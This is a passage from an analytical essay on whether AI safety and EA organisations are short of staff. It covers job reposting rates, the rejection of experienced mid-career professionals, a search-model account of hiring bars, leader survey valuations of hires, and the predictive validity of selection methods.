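Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for an online panel, repeats the claim that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants and other openings only a few, and attributes it to "two recent analyses". The residency's organisers had made the same claim from their own experience and anecdotes from organisations they knew, and a manager of that residency was on the panel. Several people may be repeating what they heard from the same employers. In a small set of interviews in 2026, however, one research organisation said it had filled its operations post through a referral and no longer counted hiring among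 its main problems.

Still, employers claim to be short of only some kinds of people. One participant in Ball's discussion would have been keen to hire tens or even hundreds of people as researchers, but found it much harder to find anyone who could develop and carry out a research strategy independently. An employer who only wanted more applications would have little reason to admit to a surplus of good researchers. This admission makes the complaints about a shortage of managers and strategists more believable, although it does not show how many posts are empty.

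What employers do would be better evidence. If they really are short of people, vacancies should stay open for a long time, the same jobs should be advertised again, some hiring rounds should end without a hire, and employers should eventually raise pay or relax their requirements.

Animal Advocacy Careers has measured one of these signs on its own job board, where 18% of high-impact jobs were reposted, compared with 2.5% of the rest. If its total of 3,000 jobs includes both groups, that is about 68 high-impact jobs and 65 others. The 18% rate would be hard to interpret on its own because employers also repost jobs they have filled, for instance when a new hire leaves or they want a second person for the same role, but it is about seven times the rate for other jobs on the same board.

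The two groups of jobs differ in more than the skills they require. The high-impact jobs were also at organisations that certain funders supported, so the higher rate could reflect those organisations' pay or standards. A fairer test would compare different jobs at the same organisations.

Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI safety. The 80,000 Hours board probably posted some jobs more than once, but no one has worked out how many, or whether they were reposted because a search failed or because the employer wanted several people. AIS Hiring Snapshot could measure how long vacancies last by repeating its count every month, but so far it covers only one date. A vacancy can also disappear without a proper hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions a few organisations that have struggled for a long time to find a leader, and notes that when a leader leaves, a researcher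 may take over out of duty, which makes the post look filled from outside.

Failed hiring rounds are just as poorly documented. Coefficient Giving has had trouble finding good candidates for its grantmaking programmes, and one of the employers in the 2019 account of 20 job applications hired nobody, but such cases are not enough to estimate how often hiring rounds fail.

Some evidence suggests that employers have relaxed their requirements for grantmakers. Career advice from 80,000 Hours describes grantmaking as a job for people who already know a field well. Yet Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, got the job straight after graduate school, and Jake Mendel, who works there, has written that even junior grantmakers can help develop its strategy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports another grantmaker's view that few candidates are both experienced and committed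 to the mission, so it is usually better to hire a committed young person and give them time to learn. An employer would probably do this if it could not find the people it really wanted. But the same grantmaker, who had also started young, thought that experience in political advocacy was worth less than people assume, so the employer may not have lost much by hiring less experienced people.

Pay levels provide little evidence of a generalist shortage. If employers were competing for scarce generalists, pay for those jobs should be catching up with pay for technical ones. But technical jobs still tend to pay better than field-building jobs, and no one has published figures that show whether the gap is closing.

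## Why experienced professionals from other fields are turned away

AI safety employers say they lack senior staff, but they reject people with 15 or 20 years' experience in other fields, sometimes for posts advertised as junior. Either these applicants lack something the jobs require, or employers fail to see that they have it. Much of the disagreement over which is true is about "context", a word employers use for several different things.

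### What applicants with long careers went through

In 2026, a small team who were themselves trying to move into AI safety interviewed 18 experienced professionals making the same move, and seven leaders and recruiters already in the field. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, government, law and healthcare. Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

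Most of the 18 participants came forward after the team published an earlier article about how hard it is to get into the field, so people who had found it easy were unlikely to take part. The team also did not separate those who had found work from those still looking. For each rejection, only the applicant's account is available.

One interviewee who applied to manage a small team went through eight stages in eight months. These included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders, and a trial period doing the actual job. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know their earlier work. Seven of the 18 interviewees eventually felt they could not keep investing in the move. Five turned to their own projects instead.

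Employers often gave no reason for a rejection, and the advice people did get was vague. Someone with ten years' experience in product management was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had told them that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. They said this in general conversation and about specific projects, never about a particular job. Their remarks are hard to reconcile with employers' complaints that they can't find people with government experience.

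Five people involved in hiring said that questions meant to test a candidate's values mostly tested familiarity with the community: which events the candidate had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they knew the vocabulary. Newcomers will do badly on such questions, however much they care about the problem. But one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Some of the rejected professionals may have been less suitable than their years of experience suggest.

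### Good candidates whom nobody hires

In summer 2026, a participant in the Generator Residency for generalists worked on matching experienced operations people with jobs. Of the 27 searches for senior operations staff they reviewed in mid-July, covering the previous six months, only seven had led to a hire. Many had been running for at least four months, often with hundreds of applicants. In extreme cases, a team of fewer than ten had the equivalent of one full-time person working on the search for months.

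The matchmaker called this a rough investigation. It counts recent searches as unfilled along with old ones, and some of the posts were filled within the next month. It is still better evidence of a shortage than employers' general complaints, because it is based on actual searches.

The matchmaker talked to about 100 people, some 40 of whom had more than ten years' experience, and found dozens who seemed to have senior operations experience, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to reducing the risks. The matchmaker had assumed that hardly anyone had all three. Most of this group had taken several BlueDot courses, and many had discovered AI safety only in the past six months. Hiring managers had told the matchmaker to expect senior people to take 12 to 18 months to change fields, compared with six to nine for junior people, but some in this group had already quit their jobs or moved across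 the world.

Employers tended to reject experienced professionals either at once, often without a reply, or at the last stage, for poor cultural fit. Some had taken a week off work for in-person tests before being told this. The matchmaker gave several reasons for the rejections. Many employers want excellent knowledge of AI safety even for finance or legal work that does not use it. Some of the people running the searches are fairly junior and have never done senior operations work. Candidates who have read about AI risk for years may never mention it, because people don't usually discuss their reading in job interviews. When a strong candidate finishes second, the employer often doesn't refer them to other employers, who then have to start their own searches from scratch.

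If dozens of suitable people were available for about 20 unfilled posts, more of them should have been hired. Either the matchmaker overrated the candidates or the employers were too strict. Taking several introductory courses shows interest and some knowledge, but not that a person can run operations at a research organisation. The matchmaker had also never seen most of these people work, whereas the employers who rejected them at the last stage had at least tested them.

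The waste of candidates who come second is easier to fix. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes Talent Commons, a directory where organisations can share data on applicants who consent. Kairos, which helps run the residency, is preparing a pilot with MATS and others. The directory would save good candidates from starting again, but it could also spread one employer's misjudgement to the others.

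### The case for judging cultural fit

A reader who has taught BlueDot courses argued in reply to the matchmaker that rejecting people who plainly don't fit an organisation's culture at the first stage saves everyone time. At the last stage, it is hard to explain the problem without being rude, and an explanation would help the next candidate hide it. A long record of competence doesn't help a candidate whose competence was never in doubt. The reader also thought employers should pass on the names of people who narrowly missed a job, but not of people who would fit badly.

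The reader also defended asking for more knowledge than a job needs, arguing that people who share an outlook work together more easily and that an organisation can later promote them into other roles. The reader added that other organisations may take a hire as an endorsement and give that person a job they are unsuited to. The reader thought it unfair to dismiss managers who had become wary after hiring outsiders, since those managers had been open-minded enough to try.

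This is a reasonable defence of caring about fit, but it does not show that employers judge fit well. Employers don't explain the criterion because doing so would help people fake it, so candidates and outside observers cannot check whether an employer applied it properly. Some candidates failed at the first stage with one employer and at the last stage with another. The reader took this as a bad sign, but the same pattern would appear if first-stage decisions were close to random. The reader ended by agreeing that so many searches without a hire suggested a desperate need for more people.

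Another reader suspected that some organisations were not ready for a senior hire. A senior person expects to make decisions and may disagree with the founders, and a young founder who has never managed anyone may find that uncomfortable. The organisation might then search indefinitely or repeatedly reject candidates for poor fit. From outside, this would look the same as a careful employer turning down people who really did not fit.

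### Three things called context

**Knowledge of the arguments and the field** is probably the quickest to acquire. According to *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, it includes the main risks, what each organisation does and why, concepts like expected value, and well-known books. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that a mid-career professional could learn enough from about a week's reading and a weekend workshop.

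The team that interviewed the 18 professionals had earlier asked senior staff at AI safety organisations about hiring generalists. Several said a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most such jobs in weeks, while professional judgement and outside contacts take years, sometimes decades, to build. If they are right, teaching an experienced manager about AI risk is usually quicker than waiting for someone who already understands it to gain management experience. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

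These findings rest on seven conversations, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. The team approached about 20 organisations, and most of those that took part worked on governance or field-building. A reader who used to run AI Safety ANZ, a small group in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. The reader, who admitted to having little management experience, said people can learn a short summary of each side's views and wrongly believe they understand them.

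The estimates may differ because they refer to different depths of knowledge. A week's reading might be enough to follow a meeting, and a few weeks' might be enough for most operations jobs, but advising funders on strategy would take longer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that even junior field-builders need knowledge they can't get from a reading group. It describes someone who relied on a six-month fellowship with a mentor to move from organising EA groups into field-building.

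Training providers are trying to shorten the time it takes to gain context in the field. BlueDot's *Programs* page advertises a fellowship offering "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks", though an advertisement is poor evidence of how much people learn. BlueDot's *Context Week* brought 24 people, some of them already in the field, to Berkeley for four days in late summer 2026 to read primary sources, debate from assigned positions and compare strategies. It is too early to know whether employers will accept such courses in place of years in the community.

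Commitment to the goal is different from knowledge, because someone can understand an organisation's work well without caring much whether it succeeds. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) described having a job outside AI where they knew the product and why the company was building it, but did not think the product was very good and would probably leave for something better.

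No one knows how long it takes to become committed. Some applicants are committed when they first apply, but showing it can take months. Years in the movement are some evidence that a person will stay, but so is giving up a good salary, as at least three of the 18 professionals had done while supporting families. Some of the leaders in the earlier interviews thought that applying for a job at AI safety salaries showed a good deal of commitment. Others gave commitment more weight than knowledge because they found a lack of it harder to fix after hiring. The interviewers suspected that managers sometimes mistake unfamiliarity with the field's language for indifference to its aims.

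**Shared habits of reasoning** are what people often seem to mean by cultural fit. In many AI safety organisations, staff explain their reasoning in unusual detail, ignore professional conventions they see no point in, and compare projects by how much good each does for its cost. Someone who knows the arguments and wants to reduce the risks can still find this a difficult way to work. Nobody has produced a good estimate of how long these habits take to learn. The reader who replied to the matchmaker doubted that online courses could teach them and thought meeting in person would work better. A sceptical commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* similarly thought that most people need help to learn another way of seeing the world.

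### Which jobs justify the requirement

Deep knowledge of AI risk matters most when a person regularly decides which risks or projects deserve attention and nobody else is likely to catch their mistakes. This is true of grantmakers, strategy researchers and people who design training programmes for the field, but not of most accountants, payroll managers or web designers. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* makes a similar division, with context mattering less in operations, communications, information security and practical technical research, and more in field-building, theoretical research, broad policy strategy and management.

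Management is the hardest case, and also the area where employers most often report a shortage. According to the same article, employers are likely to prefer a less experienced person who shares their outlook to an experienced one who may argue with them about which risks matter. It adds that managers will expect older people to be harder to persuade. That may be true on average, but it is a poor reason to reject a particular applicant.

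*Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* argues that employers should look for experienced managers with the right skills, check their ethics and enthusiasm, and let them learn the rest after they start. Good senior managers are used to being headhunted, so they rarely apply for jobs with 200 other applicants, and they have little time to read about a new field before anyone offers them work. They are also used to learning fast in unfamiliar roles. The article gives no example of an AI safety organisation that has hired this way, though the hire who learned enough in weeks comes close.

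How much AI safety context a manager needs probably depends on what they will decide. A head of operations who runs recruitment and budgets needs to understand what colleagues are trying to do, and a few weeks of reading and conversation may be enough for that. Someone who chooses the organisation's research priorities needs more. In a team of eight, the same person may do both, so small organisations have a better reason than large ones to ask for context. Employers also disagree about research managers. One leader in the generalist interviews thought a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought seniority mattered more.

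The requirement looks more like a test of familiarity when employers measure it by things the job doesn't involve. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* lists several such measures, including how many AI safety newsletters a person follows and whether they have signed up to the field's directories of people. These might show interest, but they are weak evidence of whether someone can run an office. Using them at the first stage of hiring does even more harm, because the employer may then never look at the applicant's professional skills. To find out whether a newcomer can learn the arguments, an employer could send them a few papers and discuss the papers with them a week later.

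Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months trying to enter the field. In that time she led a redesign of one organisation's events page and rebranded and redesigned another's whole website, both for free. She had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work. People repeatedly advised her to write publicly to show her commitment and clear thinking. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that he was also sceptical of this advice. He thought applicants should show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to do, which usually doesn't involve writing. Marais's redesigns were surely better evidence of that than an essay on AI risk would have been.

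### How outsiders perform once hired

The most useful evidence would be a record of how outsiders perform after being hired, but nobody seems to have published one. Outsiders have succeeded in institutional work, but some managers remember outsiders who did badly. The grantmaker in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* who favoured committed young hires also said that experienced people from outside the community are not always a good choice, though the same is true of insiders. A manager who has hired two outsiders and seen one fail can't tell whether outsiders fail more often than insiders.

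A fair comparison would follow people hired into similar jobs from inside and outside the field, and check after a year how well they were doing and whether they had stayed. It would also record why any hires failed, because the right change to hiring depends on whether an outsider never understood the arguments, didn't care about the goal or was a bad manager. Other kinds of experience may predict success better than context does. In the generalist interviews, the person with the most direct experience of hiring said the best sign for operations jobs was previous work at a non-profit, whether or not it was in AI safety.

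Even a comparison like this would leave out the people employers rejected. The matchmaker's referrals could help a little, because they are experienced people employers might otherwise have missed. By late summer it had made about 60 referrals, but few had led to offers, and the earliest was only two weeks old.

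## How high employers set the bar, and when an empty post is better than a hire

An employer may be right to turn down a competent applicant and leave the post empty if it has a good chance of finding someone better soon. Economists treat this decision as a search problem. After each round of applications, the employer can hire the best candidate so far or keep looking, and it should hire when it expects to gain less from searching further than it would lose from the delay.

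A candidate's value here means what they would add to the organisation's work in a year, minus their salary, the time managers spend on them and any other costs. The expected gain from searching further is the chance of finding someone better, multiplied by how much more that person would add over their whole stay. While the post is empty, the organisation loses the value the best candidate so far would have added, and staff spend time on more advertising, tests and interviews. That candidate may also take another job in the meantime.

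Leaving that last risk aside, let x be the yearly value of the best candidate so far, d the delay in years, c the cost of the extra search, p the chance of finding someone better and g the extra value of that person over their whole stay. The employer should hire now if

p × g < d × x + c

As x rises, better candidates become rarer and the employer loses more by waiting. The hiring bar is the value of x at which the two sides are equal.

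If the best candidate so far would add $200,000 a year above their cost, a three-month delay loses $50,000. The median difference in value between the first and second choice for a junior post was also $50,000 in a 2024 survey of EA leaders. A longer search that could gain only that much would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. The table adds $20,000 for staff time and takes its other gains from the same survey's figures for senior posts.

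| Extra value of a better candidate | Chance of finding one in three months | Expected gain | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Certain | $50,000 | $70,000 | Hire now |
| $225,000 | 1 in 4 | $56,250 | $70,000 | Hire now |
| $225,000 | 1 in 2 | $112,500 | $70,000 | Wait |
| $455,000 | 1 in 4 | $113,750 | $70,000 | Wait |

An employer loses much less by waiting when the best candidate so far would add little above their cost. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives the example of three candidates who would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and would each take up $100,000 of a manager's time. After subtracting that time, the first is worth $50,000, the second $10,000 and the third nothing. The first is worth five times as much as the second despite producing only 36% more.

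An employer that could hire the second candidate today loses only $2,500 by waiting three months. Finding someone like the first would be worth an extra $120,000 if they stayed for three years. Even if the search costs $20,000, a 19% chance of finding them justifies the wait. The example is invented and ignores salaries, but it shows how an employer can reasonably reject someone who would do useful work, and the bar rises with the amount of management a new hire needs.

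### What employers say the difference is worth

The most direct figures are in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, for which the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders from organisations that support the EA movement. It asked how much money it would take, in a typical hiring round, to "make you indifferent about hiring your second most preferred applicant" instead of the first. The average answer was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. A participant in the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* gave the medians as $50,000 and $225,000.

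Ball put no weight on these figures, partly on the grounds that the survey had only seven respondents. But that number comes from a separate, shorter survey of other EA organisations. Some of the 25 respondents to this one do seem to have skipped the hiring questions, since the averages are consistent with 18 or 19 answers.

Rethink Priorities also asked leaders how much money would make up for not filling the post at all. The average answer was $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one. On average, leaders valued even their second choice at about $190,000 more than an empty junior post and $995,000 more than an empty senior one. The median value of a junior second choice was lower, at $95,000. Rethink Priorities comments that this may be close to what a hire costs, in which case the second choice might often not be worth hiring.

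Whether a second choice worth $95,000 is worth hiring depends on how respondents understood the question. An organisation that leaves a post empty saves the salary, so anyone who answered carefully would already have subtracted it from the hire's value. If respondents did this, the second choice is well worth hiring, but if they forgot, the $95,000 barely covers the salary.

The respondents may well have forgotten, because they had 30 minutes for a long survey. One later said that they and many others found it very hard and rather rushed. Individual answers to the hiring questions typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The respondents also came from organisations that build the movement, and the organisers chose many of them for their role in branding and funding decisions, so AI safety employers might have answered differently.

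The questions don't specify how many years of work the answers should cover, which greatly affects how high the bar should be. Suppose an employer can hire its second choice now, or spend three months and $20,000 looking for someone as good as its usual first choice. If the average figures cover three years of work, searching is worthwhile when the chance of finding such a person is above 40% for a junior post or 23% for a senior one. If they cover one year, the chance must be above 76% for a junior post or 59% for a senior one. An employer that expects the most important work on AI risk to be over in a year or two should therefore accept people it would otherwise reject, because it would have less time to benefit from a better hire.

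### Why high values did not lead to faster hiring

Two earlier surveys produced much larger numbers. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked leaders how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three more years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked a similar question about a recent hire who had to stop working for three years. The respondents included a few people from AI organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

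| Survey | What leaders put a price on | Junior median | Junior average | Senior median | Senior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A recent hire not being available for three more years | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million | $8.2 million |
| 2018 | A recent hire stopping work for three years | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024 | The first choice over the second | $50,000 | $89,000 | $225,000 | $455,000 |
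| 2024 | Filling the post over leaving it empty | Not given | $272,000 | Not given | $1.45 million |

The senior median tripled between 2017 and 2018 while the average fell, which suggests that the answers were too erratic to show a trend. Fewer than 30 people answered each question. (The 2017 averages are the ones 80,000 Hours gave a year later, slightly higher than those it first published.)

If a junior employee was worth $450,000 to an organisation, it is strange that it did not hire several more. 80,000 Hours later offered four possible explanations for the high values. Leaders may have been wrong, since most answered from intuition after a couple of minutes' thought and could easily have forgotten that losing an employee frees a manager's time. Recent hires may have been much better than the next-best candidates. Some organisations could raise money so easily that more donations meant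 little to them. Finally, keeping an employee means not having to find a replacement.

The last two explanations best account for the slow hiring. A leader who has more money than they can use will name a huge sum for any employee, good or average. The leaders were also valuing people they had already found, tested and trained, while a new hire would require all that work again. 80,000 Hours noted that search, selection and training can take over a year, and that an employer has to start again if the person proves unsuitable. It was unsure how much each explanation contributed, and advised against relying on the exact figures.

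The high values can therefore be consistent with slow hiring, but another answer from 2018 is harder to reconcile with it. 80,000 Hours asked how much later two equally good people could arrive and together still be worth as much as the last good hire. The median answer was two years, which implies that a hire today is worth 41% more than the same hire a year later. At that rate, a three-month delay loses about 8% of the value of everything the person would contribute. For someone worth $3 million, the median for senior hires that year, the loss is about $250,000, which is more than the median gap between first and second choice that leaders reported in 2024. Leaders who believed both figures should usually have taken a good second choice at once. 80,000 Hours had serious doubts about this question too, and some respondents had misread it.

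An employer can also offer more money to attract better candidates. In the comments to the 2017 survey, one leader guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% but raise total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need the same increase. Others were just as doubtful, and one said that more qualified people "just don't really exist". If that was right, waiting would have helped only if new people entered the field.

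### Whether only the best candidates matter

A very high bar makes most sense if people differ enormously in what they achieve. Daniel and Todd point out in *How much does performance differ between people?* that among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of total market value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author. UCLA Anderson Review cites a study in which salespeople in the top quarter were on average more than eleven times as productive as one at the 25th percentile.

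In 2012 Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis used data on researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes to argue that individual performance follows a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of output cuts the number of people who reach it by the same factor, so a few people produce much of the total. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, argue that this conclusion does not follow from the premises. They compare the power law with other distributions, including the lognormal, which is also lopsided but has fewer people at the very top. Data that do not fit a bell curve may therefore fit one of these distributions instead of a power law.

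How much an employer loses by taking its second choice depends on how output is distributed among applicants, as 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains. If 100 people apply and their output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the best applicant will be about 5% better than the second and 19% better than the tenth. If output instead follows a power law in which a quarter as many people reach each doubling of output, the best has an even chance of being at least 41% better than the second, however many people apply.

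The 2024 answers are closer to the power law. On average, leaders valued their first choice about 45% more highly than their second. One participant in Ball's discussion found this hard to believe, because it implies that an employer would be as happy with its first choice working about two-thirds of full-time hours, on the same salary, as with its second choice working full time. That comparison probably exaggerates what the leaders meant. If they had already subtracted the cost of the hire from their valuations, and that cost was $150,000, the first choice would produce only about a quarter more than the second.

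Even a quarter may overstate the gap. The same participant argued that leaders have seen what their first choice did in the job but can only imagine how the second choice would have done. Leaders also have a reason to think they chose well. The participant saw no reason why applicants to EA organisations should differ more from one another than applicants in other professions. Selection errors make the true gap smaller still, because the person an employer ranks first is not always the best.

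Much of the evidence on unequal performance also concerns results that nobody could have predicted, such as which companies became enormous, but employers have to choose before the work begins. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) recommends investing heavily in advertising and selection when performance is both very unequal and partly predictable, as it may be in research. Selection matters less where performance is more equal or less predictable. Ball thought that for a job such as marketing manager, the real difference between the top two candidates could be a fraction of 1%. That seems too low for a job that involves much judgement, but the figures for authors and start-ups are a poor guide to hiring someone to run events or payroll.

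Large differences between applicants are a better argument for choosing carefully than for leaving a post empty. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an employer that skipped a thorough process might hire its tenth choice and lose far more than the gap between its first and second. Rejecting every applicant is justified only if the employer also expects someone better to apply soon. If it has already advertised widely to a small field, the next three months may bring mostly the same people.

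### Rules of thumb and actual searches

Few employers are likely to work through a calculation like this, and simpler rules can set the bar too high. *Hiring Strategies* (2024) models several such rules. Under one, the employer accepts only applicants who score above the average of its current staff, so each hire raises the bar for the next applicant. Under another, a randomly chosen employee interviews each applicant and accepts only someone who scores higher than the interviewer, so a hire can lower the average.

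A rule that new hires must beat the team's average ignores the value lost while a post stays empty, even if it seems a sensible way to protect quality. Suppose a team's average score is 70 and an applicant scores 65. The rule rejects them even if they would add $200,000 a year more in value than they cost and nobody better is likely to apply for a year. It is unclear how many AI safety organisations use a rule like this.

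Some evidence suggests that employers could fill their posts at the bar they set. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by agent18, found that EA organisations generally seemed able to hire as many people as they wanted. For instance, Open Philanthropy set out to hire five research analysts in 2018 and did. But several of the examples concern researchers or junior staff, and an organisation may plan to hire only five people because it doesn't expect to find ten suitable ones.

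The more recent review of searches for senior operations staff, most of which had not led to a hire, suggests the opposite. An employer that rejected someone worth $200,000 a year more than they cost at the start of a four-month search would have lost about $67,000, not counting staff time. Waiting could still have been worthwhile if the employer had a good chance of finding someone much better, or if its best applicant would have added very little.

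Ball asked whether anyone had compared the quality of hires' work with how long it took to find them, and nobody in the discussion offered an example. If longer searches found people who did clearly better work, that would support a high bar; otherwise, many employers would do better to stop searching sooner.

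## How well employers can tell who is good

A hiring bar is useful only if employers can tell who is above it. They usually judge applicants from a CV, a few hours of test answers and an interview or two. The most detailed public account of how much these reveal comes from the funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which made hiring research analysts a top priority for 2018.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

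In 2018, Open Philanthropy was hiring people who could research many kinds of question. Candidates went through a résumé screen, three work tests done from home, an interview and a three-month trial in person. Open Philanthropy paid people for the tests, and those in the trial got a salary, health insurance and help with moving. Luke Muehlhauser reports in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew.

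Twelve people began the trial in September 2018, and Open Philanthropy hired four of them. It also hired a fifth applicant without a trial because their work tests were outstanding. The trials cost 36 months of pay. Open Philanthropy had also promised three months' severance to anyone who finished a trial without getting an offer. If all eight of the others received it, hiring four people took 60 months of pay.

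Muehlhauser thought the biggest lesson from Open Philanthropy's hiring was that it had strong applicants but was weak at assessing and using them. More than a hundred had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims. Yet in most cases the hiring committee could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. He doubted that it could tell in less than four to six weeks, even with a better process.

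Much of the work Open Philanthropy was hiring analysts to do was new. For example, it wanted them to evaluate its past grants but had not yet worked out how. It therefore had no finished examples to show trial candidates, who were often unsure how it would judge them. They also found the trial more stressful than the organisers had expected.

Some of the work tests came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years and knew what a good answer looked like. Muehlhauser considered these fairer and more reliable, but less relevant to the job. A new test imitated the assessment of a grant, which was closer to the real work, but it may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas.

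The hiring round does not show how many of the hundred could have done the job. Open Philanthropy hired the five people it had planned to, so it may have rejected some applicants only because it had no more posts. Muehlhauser suspected that several of those rejected could excel there in future. The work was also unusually hard to define, so the choice was probably harder than it would be for an employer hiring an accountant.

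### What Open Philanthropy changed

After the round, Open Philanthropy planned to run fewer trials and tailor each one to the person. It also began writing training materials, which Muehlhauser thought could take years to finish, and paid a few people to help improve its work tests.

Hunt (2021), in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team*, reports that by January 2021 Hunt's organization was paying people to try out new tests before any applicant saw them. Some tests went through several versions in a year before they gave useful results. Applicants usually took a work test before any interview, and staff marked it without knowing whose it was. People generally advanced only if they met a standard set beforehand. Hunt, who managed recruiting, had mostly stopped asking for cover letters because their formatting made it hard to hide the applicant's identity. Hunt does not mention a three-month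 trial.

Hunt adds that impressive résumés were surprisingly bad at predicting work test results. But Open Philanthropy compared the two only for people who had passed its basic screening, which left out the weakest résumés. Comparing hires' test scores with their later work would be a better check on the tests, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published that comparison.

### How well selection methods predict performance

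Researchers usually judge a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between scores and later performance. For many years the standard estimates came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered most of them.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
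|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same questions for everyone, scored against a guide) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The estimates differ largely because of a problem called range restriction. An employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, so a study of hires leaves out most people with low scores. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.4 with job performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the top-scoring 10%. The hires' scores vary so little that the correlation among them is only about 0.18. A researcher who studied only the hires would think the test was much worse than it is.

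Researchers therefore adjust the correlations upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too far, partly because they applied a large correction even to studies of existing staff whom the employer had hired without using that test. In 2023 Oh, Le and Roth replied that Sackett and colleagues had adjusted too little, so the true values may lie between the two columns.

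The revised figures support work tests less strongly than the old ones, but both reviews rate work tests well above an unstructured interview. Years of experience predict very little about job performance. However, the studies mostly compare people who already do similar jobs, not beginners with people who have run a department, so experience could still be useful for a head of operations.

Employers can do better by combining methods. If a work test and a structured interview each have a validity of 0.4, and their scores correlate at 0.3, the average of the two has a validity of about 0.5. A trial should do better still, because the employer watches the person do the job, but there is no comparable figure for the three-month trials that Open Philanthropy ran. The reviews cover ordinary occupations, so their averages are only a rough guide to hiring in AI safety.

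### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose that applicants' scores and their performance both follow a bell curve. Both can then be measured in standard deviations above the average applicant, with about one person in six more than one standard deviation above average. The performance an employer should expect from someone is

expected performance = validity × score

The top scorer among 100 applicants scores, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between scores and job performance is 0.4, the employer should expect that person's performance to be only 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 standard deviation above average.

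| Applicants | Average top score | Expected performance, validity 0.2 | Expected performance, validity 0.4 | Expected performance, validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

If an employer's assessments have a correlation of 0.4 with job performance, raising the number of applicants from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.3 standard deviations to the expected performance of the person hired. Raising the correlation to about 0.52 would produce the same gain with the original 100 applicants.

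The drop from 2.5 to 1.0 is an example of regression to the mean. People who come top are usually good, but they have usually also been lucky, perhaps because a question suited them or the marker was generous. They may also be good at something the test measures but the job does not need. Neither advantage helps them once they start work.

With a validity of 0.4, the top scorer among a hundred applicants has roughly a 14% chance of performing worse than the average applicant and about a 7% chance of being the best performer. The top scorer will outperform the runner-up about 54% of the time and the person in tenth place about 64% of the time.

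Given these odds, the average gap of 45% in value that leaders reported in 2024 between their first and second choices looks too large. The expected difference in performance here is only 0.14 standard deviations. For that to be worth 45% more, one standard deviation would have to be worth about three times the second choice's entire value. This is possible if performance is extremely unequal, but then the bell curve is the wrong model. A real pool also contains hopeless applications, which are easy to reject and make a selection process look more accurate than it is among serious candidates.

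Weak assessment can also help explain how a shortage and a surplus coexist. Suppose an employer will hire only someone it expects to perform at least one standard deviation above the average applicant. About 16 of 100 applicants would actually perform that well. But if the assessment's validity is 0.4, the employer will expect that performance only from someone who scores at least 2.5 standard deviations above average, and there is a 54% chance that none of the 100 will. In that case, the employer leaves the post empty and rejects all 16 of the applicants who would have performed well enough.

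If the validity were 0.6, a score of 1.7 would be enough, and about five of the same hundred applicants would reach it. The employer could then fill the post without lowering its standard or attracting anyone new. The example assumes the employer knows how weak its evidence is. An employer that took scores at face value would hire the top scorer and often be disappointed.

### What would happen if an employer ran the process again

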